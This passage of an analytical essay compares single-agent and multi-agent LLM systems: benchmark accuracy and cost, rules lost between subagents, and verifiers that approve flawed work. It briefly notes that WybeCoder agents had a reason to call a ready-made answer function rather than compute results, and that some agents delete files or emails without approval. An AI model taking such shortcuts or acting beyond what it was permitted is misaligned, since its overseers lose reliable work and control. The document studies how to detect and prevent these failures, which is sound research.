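Dividing the work clearly helps on a task that Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed to suit it in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. Each problem gives a month of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. In one version, every investor has sold shares in the same company without having bought them yet. The model must find the days on which each investor could have bought the shares cheaply enough to reach a given overall profit, then name the investor with the earliest such day.

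An expert-designed system splits this up. One agent reads the problem and fills in a form with the investors' names, the profit target and whether the earliest or the latest day counts. An ordinary program then handles the investors in parallel. For each one, it has one agent extract the relevant trades and prices and another do the calculations. The program then compares the results and picks the winner. The single agent answered each problem five times, and its most common answer was used as the final one.

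| Model | Accuracy, single agent | Accuracy, expert split | Total cost, single agent | Total cost, expert split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% | $478 | $555 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 36.1% | $15 | $5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 22.6% | $170 | $245 |

Splitting the task made GPT-5 almost perfect for little extra money. It did almost nothing for GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in finding figures and calculating with them, because splitting a task into easier parts helps only if the model can do those parts.

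It is harder to determine how much of GPT-5's gain came from using subagents, because the program coordinated them and made the final comparison, while the single agent had no such help. A better test would give a single agent the same sequence of steps in one context and use the same program to pick the winner. Shorter contexts may not be the main reason for the gain either. The average problem is roughly 4,300 tokens according to the paper's statistics, although its description of the system mentions more than 50,000.

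The expert also knew the structure of every problem in advance. Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six systems that design their own division of labour, and the best raised GPT-5's accuracy by only 6 points at almost twice the cost. An agent that decides for itself what to delegate is much like these six systems.

### Extra agents or extra attempts

Another reason for caution is that several agents make several attempts, which can improve results even without communication. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies to separate the benefit of communication from the benefit of trying more than once. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate between five agents 71.5%. A majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before the debate, was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion made the answers worse.

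In one review, a multi-agent system beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared once the single agent could also make several attempts. Multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 points less accurate than baselines with repeated attempts or a matched budget. The review draws on Tran and Kiela and on Jwalapuram and colleagues, so its averages are not independent of their results.

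Much of this evidence concerns debates and votes, in which every agent gets the same question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between agents can't add information when all of them start with the same information. A subagent that reads fifty files can give the main agent new information, because the main agent has not seen those files. But this helps only if the agents use what they receive. In the review's own experiment, agents that each held a different part of the evidence debated a question with four possible answers and did worse than random guessing.

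*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025), a broader study, found that adding agents can greatly improve or reduce performance. According to Anchan and Sen, more agents helped on some families of tasks but lowered performance by up to 70% on planning tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting when more agents help explained about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to.

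Tran and Kiela read the same study as evidence that, with equal computation, the benefits occur mainly with weaker models and harder tasks. The investor task seems to contradict this, since the strongest model gained most. The two findings are compatible if splitting a task helps mainly when a model can do the parts but not the whole task. GPT-4o could not do the parts, and a model that already scored 95% alone would have little to gain.

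Whether a single agent or a team does better can vary between models on the same task. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs along with computer-checked proofs that the programs were correct. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74.1% of the problems through separate attempts by single agents and 66.7% with a team that divided up the proof. Gemini 3 Pro solved 55.6% with single agents and 57.7% with a team. The teams could take up to 1,024 turns per problem and the single agents 512 across all attempts, so a shortage of turns doesn't explain Claude's lower score with a team. Task structure can't fully explain it either, because both models faced the same problems.

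Anthropic also advises developers to use several agents only under certain conditions. Jwalapuram and colleagues summarise its January 2026 guidance as recommending them when parts of a job benefit from separate contexts, can run at the same time or need specialised tools and prompts. Tran and Kiela report that Anthropic, in an earlier account of its own multi-agent research system, attributed much of the apparent advantage to extra computation.

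### A rule that covers the whole job

None of these comparisons reports how often a rule that applied to the whole job reached each subagent, or how often the subagents followed it. The systems' designs do show several things that can happen to such a rule.

In the investor task, the profit target and the choice between earliest and latest day apply to every investor. The first agent writes them into the form, and the program passes them on. No later agent summarises them, so they can't weaken from one handoff to the next. The form does the same job as the separate list of rules that Wang and colleagues attached to summaries. However, a mistake in the form would affect the work on every investor.

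A plan can also omit a requirement. Yuan and colleagues describe a Terminal Bench job in which agents had to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. The right build settings depended on the simulator's memory layout, but the plan didn't mention this. The agent that built the game kept adjusting other settings, while the agent that tested it kept asking for new builds. Because the building agent never received the constraint, this was a lost instruction rather than goal neglect. The problem was noticed because the game would not run. If the plan had instead omitted a requirement to write all comments in Chinese, the game would still have run and nobody would have had a reason to check.

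Looking things up on demand, as SAIGE's agents do, has the same limitation. An agent soon notices when it lacks a price or a filename and can look it up, but nothing prompts it to look for a rule it has never seen. The agent in *Delivery, Not Storage* didn't consult its notes even though its project files contained an instruction to do so.

Copying every rule into every subagent's instructions would prevent such losses, as it would in a chain of agents, but it isn't enough for rules that apply to the subagents' combined work. If a user says to change no more than five files, four subagents can each change three and stay within the limit as they understand it, but together they may have changed twelve. A rule to choose one date format and use it throughout has the same problem, since each subagent may choose a different one. Somebody has to divide the file limit or choose the format before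 the work is split up.

If the main agent copies everything to each subagent, each one also carries the full instruction load, including rules for work it will never do. The experiments on people suggest that such rules can do harm, though less when they belong to a separate sub-task. The main agent could instead give each subagent only the rules for its own part, but it might leave out one that the subagent needs. An experimenter could compare these risks by running the same subagents with all the rules and then with only those the main agent selects, counting separately the rules that were left out and the rules that subagents were given but broke.

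### Checking the work instead of dividing it

A developer can also leave the work with one agent and use a second model run to check the result. Zheng and colleagues compared this with splitting the work into subtasks, using GLM-5.2 for every role. When OneDayAgent splits a request, it creates up to six subtasks and works through them in order. Each subtask receives the answers and files from earlier ones but not the full record of how they were produced. To check a finished product, a verifier compares it with the user's original request. If the verifier finds a fault, the agent repairs that part and the verifier checks again.

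| Version | Score | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task | Tasks repaired | Tasks scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77.1% | 27.6 | 28.4 | – | 9 |
| Splitting only | 80.4% | 38.1 | 45.7 | – | 3 |
| Checking only | 80.4% | 29.7 | 29.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 82.1% | 53.6 | 51.6 | 9 | 5 |

Splitting and checking raised the score by the same amount, but checking added only about two minutes per task, while splitting added more than ten.

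The gains are uncertain. With checking only, the agent repaired four of the 104 products. Those repairs could raise the average by 3.3 points only if nearly all of them took a product from zero to full marks. Seven fewer tasks scored zero, so at least three of those improvements came without a repair. Chance differences between runs must account for some of the gain, and they could equally have affected the version that split the work.

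The verifier also missed most of the flawed products. In the version with both features, 46 products lost at least one point, but the verifier had sent back only nine, so at least 37 imperfect products passed the check. Some of the benchmark's criteria may go beyond what the request stated, and the judge model that awarded the points makes mistakes, but the verifier still accepted too much flawed work to be a strong safeguard for rules.

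In the example that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, the user wanted changes to a slide presentation. The editing step failed, the verifier found that there was no presentation, and the agent then produced it. A missing file is much easier to detect than one slide with the wrong citation style.

A separate check should help with neglect, because the verifier starts from the original request, has a light task load, and only has to check the rules. In Kruthof's experiment, by contrast, the unreliable checklists came from the model that had just written the proposal. But the verifier here ran on the same model as the agent and may share its tendencies. It may also miss more broken rules as the list grows, as GPT-4o did when it graded replies in Harada and colleagues' study.

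Some teams use a check to enforce a rule that the agents have a reason to break. In *WybeCoder*, the program's specification sometimes contained a ready-made function that an agent could call to get the answer. Gloeckle and colleagues required code that computed the answer step by step, with its own loops and stored values. They put detailed rules in the prompts and had a judge model examine the finished code. A check of the finished code suits a rule whose violation is visible there and does no harm before the check.

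Checking the finished work isn't enough to enforce many rules for agents. A verifier can't tell from a finished program whether the agent backed up each file before changing it, so it would need a record of the run. If the rule was to delete no emails without approval, a check at the end can report the deletions but may not be able to reverse them. For such a rule, the check has to come before the action, when the agent asks the surrounding program to run the command.
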